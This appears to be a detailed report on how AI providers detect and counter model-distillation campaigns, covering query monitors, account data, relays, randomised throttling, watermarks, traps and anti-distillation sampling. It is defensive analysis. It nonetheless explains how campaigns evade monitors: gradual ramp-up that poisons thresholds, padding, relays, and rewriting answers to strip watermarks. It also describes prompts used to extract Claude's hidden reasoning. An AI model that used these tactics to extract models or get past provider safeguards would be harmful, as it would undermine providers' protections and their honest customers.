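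In a controlled experiment with an image classifier, Khilar simulated 100 accounts, 20 of which belonged to a campaign of 10,000 queries. The monitoring system caught every campaign, but detection fell to zero when Khilar added a single cluster of ten innocent accounts that sent half their queries to one narrow region. Innocent clusters of this kind scored 83 to 159 for concentration, while the campaigns scored 26 to 30, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the innocent clusters would also miss the campaigns.

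Real traffic was much less coordinated in the first WildChat period than in the later one. Khilar divided the top eigenvalue of the hollowed table by its value after shuffling queries between accounts, so a ratio of 1 means that accounts resemble each other no more than chance would produce. The ratio was 1.14 on the development weeks, which came from the first period, and 2.22 on the untouched weeks a few months later. A provider that measured the ratio only in the first period would have badly underestimated the later value.

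Over the same interval, the basic monitor's detection rate for padded campaigns fell from 21% to 0%, and multi-group selection's fell from about 40% to 0%. But hollowed selection's rose slightly, from 44–48% to 50–57%. Whether a campaign is visible therefore depends not only on the ratio but also on whether the innocent groups deviate in a similar direction to the campaign, how many of them there are, and how the detector ranks them.

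Detection may also be easier in WildChat than on a commercial API. WildChat's users were people chatting with a free assistant, whereas API customers run programs that send templated prompts on schedules, often from several accounts. That could make detection considerably harder on an API, but it could instead be easier there if businesses' tasks are so varied that few of their accounts resemble one another.

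### Thresholds that drift

To keep up with changing habits, Khilar compared each week with the month before it and updated the thresholds from whole past weeks. Even so, when the thresholds came from the previous eight weeks, only the basic monitor met the 1% false-alarm target on the development weeks, with a rate of 0.7%. The other methods in the main comparison had false-alarm rates between 2.9% and 14.2%.

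Khilar's comparison included a version of the window test from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. This version had a false-alarm rate of 11.6% on WildChat, compared with 0.3% in the test's original experiments. The two versions differed in some settings, including reference batch size, but the more important difference is probably that the WildChat reference came from earlier weeks, when people were asking about other things.

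The window test could still detect campaigns under drift, but choosing its threshold in advance was difficult. When Khilar set every threshold with hindsight to give exactly 1% false alarms, the window test caught 58% of maths campaigns, compared with 80% for the basic monitor. Overall, the window test ranked campaigns above clean weeks slightly more consistently than the basic monitor did.

### Campaigns that start slowly

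Regular updates create a weakness of their own, because the early traffic of a campaign that grows gradually becomes part of the record the provider uses to decide what is normal. Khilar simulated a campaign that built up over eight calibration weeks, then measured how often each detector caught it at full size on the untouched weeks.

| Detector | Sudden start | Gradual start |
|---|---|---|
| Basic monitor, thresholds from all past weeks | 80% | 2% |
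| Basic monitor, thresholds from eight past weeks | 79% | 32% |
| Hollowed selection | 98% | 32% |
| Multi-group selection | 89% | 0% |

A longer record gives little protection. Suppose a provider keeps 40 scores from each of 30 past weeks, or 1,200 in total. The 1% threshold is then at about the twelfth highest score. If one week contains the campaign, and at least 12 of that week's scores are higher than all the innocent ones, the campaign determines the threshold despite the 29 clean weeks.

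The window test has the same weakness when its reference data is contaminated. When attackers' queries made up 10% of that data, the test flagged 93.9% of clean windows and none of the windows in which the attacker had a 10% share. Different researchers found this using different data and detectors, so the problem is not limited to Khilar's monitor.

A provider could keep a frozen copy of early traffic that a new campaign cannot have touched. On the development weeks, this raised the basic monitor's detection rate for a gradual campaign from 12% to 44%, but it also raised false alarms to 5.2% because the copy goes out of date. Khilar recommends keeping both kinds of record and checking how the thresholds move. A threshold that rises steadily for two months could indicate a growing campaign, though a new school term could have the same effect.

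### When colluders are rare

Khilar tested colluder shares well below the 14% to 50% of the main experiments by keeping the campaign at 50 accounts and enlarging the innocent population with accounts pooled from different weeks of the year. The table shows the percentage of maths campaigns caught. The thresholds were set with hindsight to give 1% false alarms, which a real provider could not do.

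| Accounts | Colluders' share | Basic monitor | Hollowed selection | Multi-group selection | Multi-group selection, padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

Hollowed selection is the best detector in small populations, but its performance drops sharply between 1,000 and 2,500 accounts because it picks the wrong group. When Khilar gave the monitor the list of colluding accounts, their score was above the threshold at every population size, so the campaign was still detectable once the right group was chosen. Among 10,000 accounts, however, three innocent groups ranked above the unpadded campaign and eight above the padded one. Multi-group selection did much better because it also considers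 lower-ranked groups.

Its advantage mostly disappears when the threshold has to be chosen without hindsight. The best practical thresholds Khilar found for it gave a false-alarm rate of 5% among roughly 5,000 to 7,500 accounts. At that rate, it caught 53% to 100% of unpadded campaigns and 3% to 10% of padded ones. When the colluder share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that kept to the intended false-alarm rate and caught campaigns reliably.

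Detection may be even harder in real populations, because pooling accounts from different weeks removes much of the innocent coordination caused by shared homework deadlines or news events. Khilar had hoped to test larger populations from a single week, but the untouched weeks contained at most 469 sufficiently active accounts.

Dividing the accounts into small groups does not help, because it also separates the colluders from one another. Khilar ran 352 tests in which each small window contained one colluder, and every detector failed in all of them.

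But campaigns can be far larger than 50 accounts. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported would be 2.4% of a service with a million accounts. The number of colluders matters as well as their share. Their eigenvector rises above random noise only if the average similarity of their deviations exceeds about √(A/r)/K, where A is the total number of accounts, K is the number of colluders and r is the number of components in each deviation. In the population of 10,000, this threshold was 0.082 and the measured similarity was 0.61, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction. If both A and K were a hundred times larger, the threshold would be a tenth as high.

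But the obstacle in these experiments was innocent groups that ranked higher, not random noise. A service with a hundred times as many customers probably has many more such groups, and nobody can tell from WildChat which effect would be larger.

Comparing accounts works much better when the provider already knows part of the campaign. Khilar assumed that other evidence, such as payment records, had exposed 30% of the colluders. Adding the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs recovered 96% to 100% of all colluders, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. This test again used thresholds chosen in hindsight, and it assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

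### Comparing when accounts are active

Accounts can also resemble one another in their timing. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, used only the times at which requests arrived and their answers finished. If a program has eight workers that share 40 accounts, and each worker waits for one answer before sending the next request, at most eight accounts are busy at any moment. The accounts take turns, so the total number of requests in progress stays unusually steady. A simple measure of this is

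R = (variance of the total) / (sum of the accounts' separate variances).

Independent customers give R = 1. Eight workers that are each busy 80% of the time and choose accounts at random give R = (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2. R does not depend on the content of the requests, so in principle it could expose a campaign that uses real users' prompts.

Khilar added simulated campaigns to three hours of logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. When given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest above innocent accounts in 94% to 100% of comparisons for several common ways of dividing requests among accounts. It needed 20 minutes of data from 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. When no campaign accounts were known in advance, a search for one common type of campaign failed in all three hours of logs.

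Innocent coordination can also cause false alarms. A simulated company that spread one queue of work over ten accounts looked exactly like a campaign. The real logs contained a group of 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to the same model, which strongly suggests that one program was distributing the work. Khilar could not tell who ran it or whether it was legitimate. If innocent groups outnumber campaigns ten to one and the method flags both at the same rate, about ten out of eleven alarms will be wrong.

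## The case for relying on volume, coverage and account data

When a campaign's queries look like those of ordinary customers, a provider can still examine how many arrive, how wide a range they cover, who sends them and by what route. Khilar's results give this approach some support. Once other evidence had exposed 30% of a campaign's accounts, comparing queries found nearly all the rest.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a similar approach. Anthropic uses metadata (information about a request other than its content) and signs of irregular activity to find accounts belonging to proxy services, which resell access to its models. It then tries to trace the whole group of accounts to one organisation, instead of banning them one at a time.

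### Volume

Training a student model takes many answers, so an extraction campaign usually sends many queries in total, but the attacker chooses how many accounts to spread them across. If a campaign spreads N queries a day evenly across K accounts, each account sends N/K. If the provider limits each account to L queries a day, the attacker can still send all N by using N/L accounts.

The table gives average rates for four of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in September.

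| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 3,500 | 92 | about 470 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot (relay) | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

These are Anthropic's allegations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Alibaba average is probably too high, because 3,500 is the number of accounts at the campaign's peak, and one of the two pools Alibaba used had nearly 5,000. With 5,000 accounts active throughout, the average would be about 330. On the busiest day, the average was about 860.

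The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came to about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted. Each account would have averaged about 22 exchanges a day over one month, or about 7 a day over three months.

An average of 470 requests a day is about one every three minutes, day and night. Few people chat at that pace, but a business whose software calls the model for its customers easily could. The same volume can therefore be strong evidence against a personal subscription and no evidence against a business account.

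In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend checking how heavily subscriptions are used. According to the agencies, Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, who would use each subscription far more than one person normally does. The agencies also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for accounts that send requests at the rate of a large company.

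The relay in the last row of the table would pass any such test. Its accounts each sent about 39 requests a week, while the typical accounts in Khilar's simulations sent about 33. At the relay's rate, Alibaba would have needed nearly 300,000 accounts to collect as much as it did. A volume limit can therefore be useful even if it catches nobody, because it forces the attacker to open more accounts, each of which may leave evidence in its payment or registration details.

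Splitting a campaign across accounts does not change how many queries the service receives on each topic. Khilar tested a scan of these totals on the 17 untouched weeks. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 61% of campaigns that used a maths dataset, 37% of padded ones and 10% of those that used real prompts reweighted towards maths. The 10% is low, but the best of the three monitors that compared accounts caught only 4% of the same campaigns. The scan's false-alarm rate rose to 11.3% when the windows held all of a week's active accounts.

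Topic totals are less useful on a large service. If 100,000 accounts each sent 33 queries a week and 1.48% were about maths, the service would receive about 49,000 maths queries. A campaign of 1,640 queries would add about 3%, which the rise in maths queries at the start of a school term could easily hide. A campaign on Alibaba's scale, with more than 11 million exchanges a week, would be much harder to hide this way.

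### Coverage

Coverage is how widely a set of queries ranges over what a model can do. Extraction can make coverage unusually narrow. In February, Anthropic listed heavy traffic concentrated in a few areas among the hallmarks of an attack. Extraction can also make coverage unusually even, because an attacker gains little from getting the same answer twice, while customers ask popular questions again and again.

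A provider calculates coverage from the queries themselves, so two groups of accounts whose queries follow the same joint distribution will have the same distribution of coverage scores, whatever formula the provider uses. Coverage therefore can't reveal a group whose queries match those of innocent customers in every respect, including how much they overlap between accounts. It is easier for an extractor to make each account's queries look innocent separately, and coverage across the group can help detect extraction in that case.

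Suppose 50 accounts each send 30 different problems from a collection of 10,000. If the accounts belonged to 50 students who chose at random, any two students would have an average of 30 × 30/10,000, or 0.09, problems in common. There are 1,225 pairs, so the provider would expect about 110 overlaps. An attacker who controls all 50 accounts and divides the collection among them so that no problem is sent twice would produce none. Each account would look ordinary, but having no overlaps at all would be almost impossible by chance.

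The provider can notice this only if it knows which 50 accounts to compare. Thousands of other accounts also have overlaps, which would hide the 110 missing ones. Coverage becomes much more useful once payment records or other evidence have linked the accounts.

Linked accounts also let a provider follow a campaign over time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same change in a single account would have been weak evidence of extraction, because many innocent customers try a new model on its first day. Anthropic also had evidence from comparing the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans.

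### Payment, network, device and timing data

Account data can reveal a campaign even when its queries reveal nothing. If X stands for a group's queries and Z for its account data, the total evidence per group is

D(P₁(X,Z)‖P₀(X,Z)) = D(P₁(X)‖P₀(X)) + average of D(P₁(Z|X)‖P₀(Z|X)),

where the average is over the campaign's queries. The first term is the evidence from the queries, and it is zero if they match ordinary ones. The second measures how unusual the account data are for customers who send such queries.

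This second term can be large. Suppose half of a campaign's accounts have some feature that only 1% of innocent accounts have. On average, checking one colluding account for it gives

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.6 nats.

That is equivalent to about 60 queries from the campaign in the earlier table with a 5% useful share. But the feature would not be enough to show that an individual account is colluding, because when colluders are rare, most accounts with the feature are innocent. It is more informative when shared by accounts that also resemble one another in other ways.

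DeepSeek's campaign in the February announcement is the best documented example. It involved only about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total Anthropic reported. The accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested to Anthropic that one system was spreading requests among them. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It did not say what this metadata contained, so outsiders cannot judge how hard it would be to remove.

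*Payment and registration.* The agencies also describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). An attacker can avoid obvious links like these. One of Alibaba's two pools used disposable email addresses and virtual cards, which are card numbers issued for online payments. Anthropic still identified and banned that pool, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other one.

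*Network addresses.* The same pool sent its requests through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes. Such proxies can also link the accounts of different customers who share them. In a case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic traced a reseller's logins to proxies also used by a group of accounts it had already banned. The reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account.

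*Devices.* Websites often check a visitor's browser fingerprint, a set of technical details about the browser and device. Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, examined a program that forges these details to open many free accounts with access to Claude. Sellers offer this type of access far below Anthropic's prices, in one case for 6% of the price. Dekker argues that defenders can use the randomness of the forged details to help catch the program. A forger who doesn't know which combinations of details real devices have can produce ones that reveal the forgery.

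*Timing.* The steady flow of requests that Khilar measured can help a provider find more accounts to add to a list of known ones, but legitimate software can also send requests steadily.

Sometimes the provider has little account data. NSA, CISA and FBI report that aggregators, services that offer several companies' models through one interface, automatically obscure information about their users, so a provider may know only which aggregator sent a request. One reseller in Anthropic's September report instead hid the content of its traffic by using a service with zero data retention, which left less for a query monitor to examine.

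Attackers also spread their work across several companies' models, so the agencies recommend that providers compare what they see. In Khilar's formula for accounts that pose as maths customers, the evidence grows with the square of the number of colluders, so a provider that sees a quarter of a campaign has only a sixteenth of the evidence. If four providers each saw a quarter and added up their evidence, they would have a quarter of what a single provider would have had from the whole campaign. A payment card or network address that appears at two companies could be much stronger evidence than these totals. However, SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for sharing so much information, and that the agencies do not say who should organise it.

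### When the account data match too

The law-matching bound, which limits power to α/π, also applies when a provider examines account data. Here, π is the probability that an innocent group resembles the campaign in both queries and account data.

Account data make imitation harder but not impossible. In the earlier example, a class that resembled the campaign in 20% of weeks limited the power to 5% at α = 1%. If the class also had matching account data in only one-twentieth of those weeks, π would fall to 1%, and the bound would no longer limit the power. An attacker could raise π again by imitating a more common kind of customer, such as people who pay with ordinary cards from home connections.

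Stolen credentials are an extreme case. An attacker who uses another company's API key appears under that company's real name, payment history and reputation, so checking for forged details doesn't help. The provider can still compare the account's current activity with its past activity. If a company suddenly sends ten times as many requests on new subjects, someone may have stolen its key, or the company may have launched a product.

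Identity checks can make it harder to open false accounts. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity after it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans those who fail. In February, it also reported stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that attackers most often exploited. These checks would not stop a company that opened an account in its own name and broke the terms by training a model on the answers.

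Account data is limited as evidence of extraction because it doesn't show what happens to the answers. Shared cards, false names and disguised locations show that someone is breaking access rules, which may be enough to close the accounts. But a reseller whose customers only want cheaper help with their work can have the same kind of accounts as one that saves every reply for training.

### Why relays are the hardest case

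Moonshot's relay sent few requests per account, and the requests came from real people. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded them to Claude and returned the replies to customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If a relay keeps each customer's requests together in one account, a monitor that uses only the queries may have nothing to detect. Khilar did not simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

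For that reason, the relay is also the best argument for account data. Anthropic identified the 5,380 accounts as fraudulent and as part of a proxy network, although their average volume was ordinary. It did not say how it first found them.

A mismatch between account data and queries is one possible clue. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, but some customers were in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. One of these customers was analysing surveillance footage from Chengdu, and another was building software for a Chinese state-owned company. Thousands of accounts that combine a Singapore location with questions about Chinese companies might be suspicious, even though neither feature is suspicious by itself. This evidence belongs to the second term of the formula above.

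The campaign as a whole was also less natural than the relayed requests. Moonshot wanted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers, but Anthropic does not normally reveal that reasoning in full, so Moonshot sent Claude further requests designed to recover it from saved exchanges. Ordinary customers would rarely do this. The 300,000 relayed requests are also equal to about 1% of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July. Anthropic might not have been able to find the relay without the other traffic.

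Other companies used real customers' requests in different ways, which would leave different evidence:

- DeepSeek relayed only selected users of coding tools such as Anthropic's own Claude Code. Selection can make a relay's traffic unusual, but these requests may have looked more like Anthropic's normal business than a random sample of DeepSeek's users would have.
- Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with its own models and replayed them to Claude later. The questions were natural, but Xiaomi decided when to send them. The earlier replies in a conversation would also have come from another model, which is unusual but can happen when an innocent customer changes provider halfway through.
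- SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. It did not have to send those queries at all.

Purchased transcripts come closest to the theoretical case in which extraction is undetectable. If a reseller records its customers' exchanges without influencing them, the queries are the same whether it later sells the records or deletes them. No test on the queries, their volume or their timing can reveal whether the reseller sells the records, so the provider can only try to find the reseller.

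Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes resellers in Beijing that advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad. A provider can learn from such advertisements that a relay exists, but not which accounts it uses or whether it keeps the answers.

### What the known campaigns leave out

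In the largest campaign that Anthropic has measured, Alibaba added the same fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. The campaign was therefore not a test of natural-looking queries. Khilar says that this prompt linked the accounts. Anthropic confirms that the prompt was present but does not say that it used the prompt to link them. Either way, a text repeated 151 million times is a content signal that a more careful attacker would not provide.

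Known campaigns are also not a fair sample of all campaigns, because they are the ones somebody detected. Suppose 10 bulk campaigns and 90 careful relays are active, and a provider finds 90% of the bulk campaigns but only 5% of the relays. It would know of nine bulk campaigns and four or five relays. About two-thirds of the known campaigns would be bulk ones, even though 90% of the active campaigns were relays.

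The rise in reported figures is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three companies in February and about 190 million to five companies in September. Extraction may have grown, Anthropic may have become better at finding it, or both. The agencies' advisory provides only limited confirmation because it relies partly on industry disclosures.

A provider could try to estimate how many campaigns it misses by comparing two detection methods, as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. If a content monitor found 12 campaigns, account data revealed 10, and 6 campaigns turned up in both, the estimate would be 12 × 10/6, or 20 campaigns, including 4 that neither method found. This holds only if the two methods miss campaigns independently. A careful relay could escape both, which would make the true number higher. Anthropic has not published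 the data for such an estimate.

### The cost to innocent customers

On 24 November 2026, an anonymous user on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said that the company did not train models. They suspected that automated tests had prompted the accusation. The tests ran whenever the company changed its AI settings, to check that its product still worked.

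Nobody has verified the story. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the user did not publish Anthropic's message or reply further in the discussion, and that Anthropic had made no public comment by 26 November. Several readers suggested that someone had stolen the company's API key. If so, the traffic could have been distillation, as Anthropic alleged, without the customer being responsible.

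But the suspected cause is plausible. Khilar's monitors also flagged benchmark runs, and account data may not solve the problem. A company's automated tests send many similar requests in bursts and save the answers, as a simple extraction campaign does. The company may also use several accounts that share a payment card and a network address, which is normal for an honest customer. SecureWorld warns that providers could mistake high-volume business customers for distillers.

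Linking accounts can multiply the harm from a mistake, because a provider that treats everyone who uses a suspicious proxy as one group can ban unrelated customers together with the attacker. Attackers deliberately share infrastructure with others. In February, Anthropic described one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some people do not know that their requests pass through a relay, as was apparently the case for Moonshot's customers.

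Cornelißen advises companies to use separate API keys for testing and for their products, and to keep records of what each automated process sends. A company that does this can show that a burst of similar requests came from its test software. It would still struggle to prove that it had never trained a model on the answers it saved.

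## The case for testing users and changing answers

The law-matching bound limits what a provider can learn by watching queries, but it assumes that the provider only watches. A provider can also slow some accounts and see whether others pick up their work, hide marks in its answers and look for them in other companies' models, or change its answers so that a student model learns less from them. The provider then no longer has to rely on evidence from the queries, so an attacker gains less by making them look ordinary.

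### Slowing accounts at random

Khilar points out that a provider's own random choices are the one resource no attacker controls. Suppose a monitor or a payment record has drawn suspicion to a group of accounts. The provider limits how much those accounts can send in randomly chosen weeks. If their operator also runs other accounts, it may move the blocked work to them, and their traffic would then tend to rise in those weeks.

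A test over twelve weeks could work like this:

1. The provider picks six of the twelve weeks at random for throttling. There are 924 possible schedules, all equally likely.
2. It measures the traffic from all other accounts on the group's topics. It subtracts the average for the normal weeks from the average for the throttled weeks.
3. It repeats this calculation for the other 923 schedules, using the same twelve weekly figures.
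4. It raises the alarm if the real schedule gives one of the nine largest differences.

If throttling does not affect other accounts, the twelve weekly figures would have been the same under any schedule. The chance that the real schedule ranks in the top nine is then at most 9 in 924, or just under 1%.

This reasoning doesn't depend on any assumption about normal traffic. A homework deadline might triple the number of maths questions in week five, but whether that week is throttled is random. Unlike the monitors described earlier, the randomised test also doesn't need a record of past traffic, which could be out of date or contaminated.

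The test takes time. With eight weeks, four of them throttled, there are only 70 possible schedules, so even the most extreme result would have a 1.4% chance of arising by coincidence. Khilar notes that twelve weekly blocks take a quarter of a year. Shorter blocks would be faster, but an attacker could more easily delay the work until the throttling ended.

In Khilar's simulations on WildChat, the false-alarm rate stayed at its intended level even as traffic drifted, and the test caught every campaign that reassigned its throttled work. But it also flagged innocent teams 82% to 98% of the time when they used failover software, which switches to another account when one stops working. The test can therefore show that accounts share an operator, but not that the operator is training a student model.

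If one in five of the innocent groups that a provider tests has failover, the test would flag 17% to 20% of innocent groups, despite a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The difficulty is the same as in the law-matching bound, except that the innocent groups now resemble a campaign in how they react rather than in what they ask.

A shared operator is still useful evidence if the accounts are registered to supposedly unrelated people. The test might also help with relays, which have to move blocked requests quickly or lose customers who are waiting for replies. Nobody has tested this, and an honest reseller would react the same way. An attacker without customers can defeat the test by waiting, but loses the weeks spent throttled.

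On a large service, the effect may be too small to see. In the earlier example of a service with 49,000 maths queries a week, a campaign that moved all of its 1,640 queries to other accounts would raise the weekly total by about 3%. If the weekly total has a standard deviation of 10%, the difference between two six-week averages has a standard deviation of about 2,800 queries, so the test would usually miss the move. The test would also slow the service for every innocent account in a suspected group for six weeks.

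### Marks that a student inherits

A provider can also look for evidence of extraction in the student itself. A watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in generated text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the same preference. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that this inherited signal is detectable even when only a small part of the student's training data was watermarked.

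A provider can detect even a very faint preference if it can collect plenty of the student's output. Suppose favoured words make up 50% of ordinary text and 51% of the student's. If the words count as independent evidence, the excess is two standard deviations in 10,000 words, which could be chance, but more than six in 100,000 words.

This test works equally well when the attacker's queries perfectly match those of real users. The mark also stays in transcripts that a reseller records and sells.

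But the test comes too late to prevent copying, and the provider has to find a suspect model and obtain its output, which it can't do if a laboratory uses its student only internally. If every customer's answers carry the same mark, finding it doesn't reveal which accounts supplied them. An innocent developer's model could also pick up the mark from training on web pages where customers had posted their answers.

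Attackers can try to remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tested three marking methods against two kinds of rewriting, paraphrasing and translation into French and back. They trained new students on the rewritten answers and measured both the mark and the students' ability, because rewriting might also spoil the training data. They found that weakening the mark this way can also make the student less capable and less like the original. An attacker who fears being identified may still find rewriting worthwhile.

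The benchmark also includes DuFFin, which leaves the answers unchanged. It asks the original model and the suspected student the same diagnostic questions and checks whether they agree more than unrelated models do. Honest customers lose no answer quality, but the provider still needs access to the suspected student.

### Leading an attacker to useless knowledge

Some extraction programs choose their next question by picking out names and concepts from the last answer. Dai and Dong (2026) designed a trap for these programs in *Let Them Steal*. For each of two subjects, they wrote 1,500 questions with true but useless answers, on topics such as obsolete medical theories, and linked each question to three others. When a user's session looks like extraction, the provider adds a sentence to its answer that mentions one of these topics. A program that follows the hint gets an answer with more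 hints, so it uses its queries on knowledge that won't help the model being trained on the answers.

Dai and Dong used GPT-4.1 as the original and gave the attacker 500 queries. Across five medical, financial and legal benchmarks, the trap reduced the student's agreement with the original from 44.0% to 37.8%. The next table shows how the effect on one medical benchmark varied with the attacker's method of choosing questions.

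| How the attacker chose questions | Queries spent in the trap | Loss of agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| From concepts in the last answer | 75.5% | 7.8 |
| From a fixed pool, by the student's uncertainty | 29.8% | 4.4 |
| From a list fixed in advance | 20.0% | 2.7 |
| From weaknesses in the student's training | 15.5% | 2.6 |
| To resemble ordinary questions | 7.7% | 0.9 |

The trap did almost nothing against ordinary-looking questions, where the loss was 0.9 points with a standard deviation of 1.1 between repetitions. The trap depends on a detector, which reacted in only 15% of these sessions. The loss also fell to 1.1 points when the first attacker in the table split its queries among 20 sessions.

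The detector flagged none of the 8,242 benign queries in the tests, but these were exam questions rather than real users' sessions. Its score rises with longer questions, words such as "explain", and more queries in a session. Dai and Dong calculate that an innocent user could reach 0.57 after 50 queries, just below the threshold of 0.6. By the same formula, that user would cross it at about the 72nd query. The harm would be small, since the only change to each answer is an irrelevant but true sentence at the end.

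### Answers that teach a student less

A provider that can't identify attackers can change the answers it gives everyone. This is harder when attackers and customers ask the same questions, because both receive the same changed answers. The provider then has to exploit what attackers do differently with the answers, such as training a model on them or combining them from many accounts.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* takes the second approach. A language model normally uses fresh random numbers to choose the words of each answer. Under this scheme, the provider groups questions by meaning, then derives the random numbers from the group and from how many times the account has asked about it. All accounts therefore share one set of random numbers for their first question in a group, another set for their second, and so on.

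One account never gets the same random numbers twice, so its answers have the same statistics as before. But several accounts that ask the same thing receive matching answers. In the simplest case, where a model generates outputs without a prompt, K accounts that each make T requests receive only T different outputs in total, instead of K × T. The theoretical bound on the gap between the student's training error and its error on new data then shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). If 50 accounts make 20 requests each, the attacker pays for 1,000 outputs but gets only 20 different ones, and the bound is about seven times as large.

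With real prompts, the loss depends on how many different questions the task includes. Matching random numbers do little harm if the accounts ask different questions, and none if the model always chooses the most probable word. Still, the student models in the paper's experiments on images, maths and code did worse under the scheme. The scheme doesn't need to detect anyone, so making queries look innocent does not defeat it. Honest users lose something only if they combine or compare answers. For example, classmates who ask the same homework question could receive identical solutions.

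Other methods make the answers worse for training. Antidistillation sampling uses a stand-in student to estimate which words would increase a real student's errors, and makes the model choose them more often. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied it on school maths problems in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* They reported that the student lost about 40% of its accuracy when the original model lost 20% of its own. They count the original as still highly useful if it solves at least 70% of the problems, but paying customers might disagree.

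MISLEADER trains the provider's model to stay accurate on normal inputs while making simulated copies less accurate. It doesn't assume that attackers send foreign inputs, but Dai and Dong include it among the defences that typically make the service worse for legitimate users.

#### Attackers who repair the damage

An attacker can process the answers before training on them. Libon and colleagues found that answers altered by antidistillation sampling often contain repeated passages. Deleting these raised the student's accuracy significantly, without any extra queries or knowledge of the defence. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah (2026) found that giving more weight to the most valuable examples also lets students recover much more ability than ordinary tests of these defences suggest.

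Further training can repair the damage too. Many developers follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from whether it succeeds. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied this to a small student trained on altered answers. When the answers had been altered only mildly, the student caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. Stronger alteration harms the student more but also makes the provider's answers worse.

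*DistillGuard* (2026) concludes that current defences fail, although it tested only one pair of original and student models. More encouragingly for providers, *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found that changing the style of a model's written reasoning still harmed the student after DIPPER, a paraphrasing program, had reworded the text. DIPPER is built on a language model from 2020, so this is weak evidence about attackers who rewrite the answers with a current one.

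### Withholding the reasoning

Providers can also give customers less information. For example, an image classifier can return only its top class. With chat models, the most valuable extra information is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic show customers only summaries of this reasoning for the o-series models and Claude 4, respectively.

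In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that the number of reasoning tokens, or pieces of words, that distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The figure therefore measures how much of Claude's reasoning text they extracted, not how many final answers they collected or how capable their student models became.

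许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the measures behind the reduction:

- Anthropic restricted access to the reasoning. With two of its newest models, for example, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier conversation that Claude receives, which had been a way to recover hidden reasoning.
- A two-stage classifier blocks requests that try to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1%.
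- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt.

The classifier looks for attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, which ordinary customers seldom make. An attacker who sends natural questions and keeps the normal replies need not trigger it, but must do without the full reasoning. 许 also reports an Anthropic experiment that illustrates this disadvantage. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

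The student trained on summaries therefore reached 89% of the other student's score. How much of the benefit of distillation it lost depends on its score before training. If it had started at 60%, for example, summaries would still have given it 11.8 of the 20.4 points it could have gained. So extracted reasoning could fall by 90% to 99% while what students learn falls by much less.

### Measuring a reduction in hidden activity

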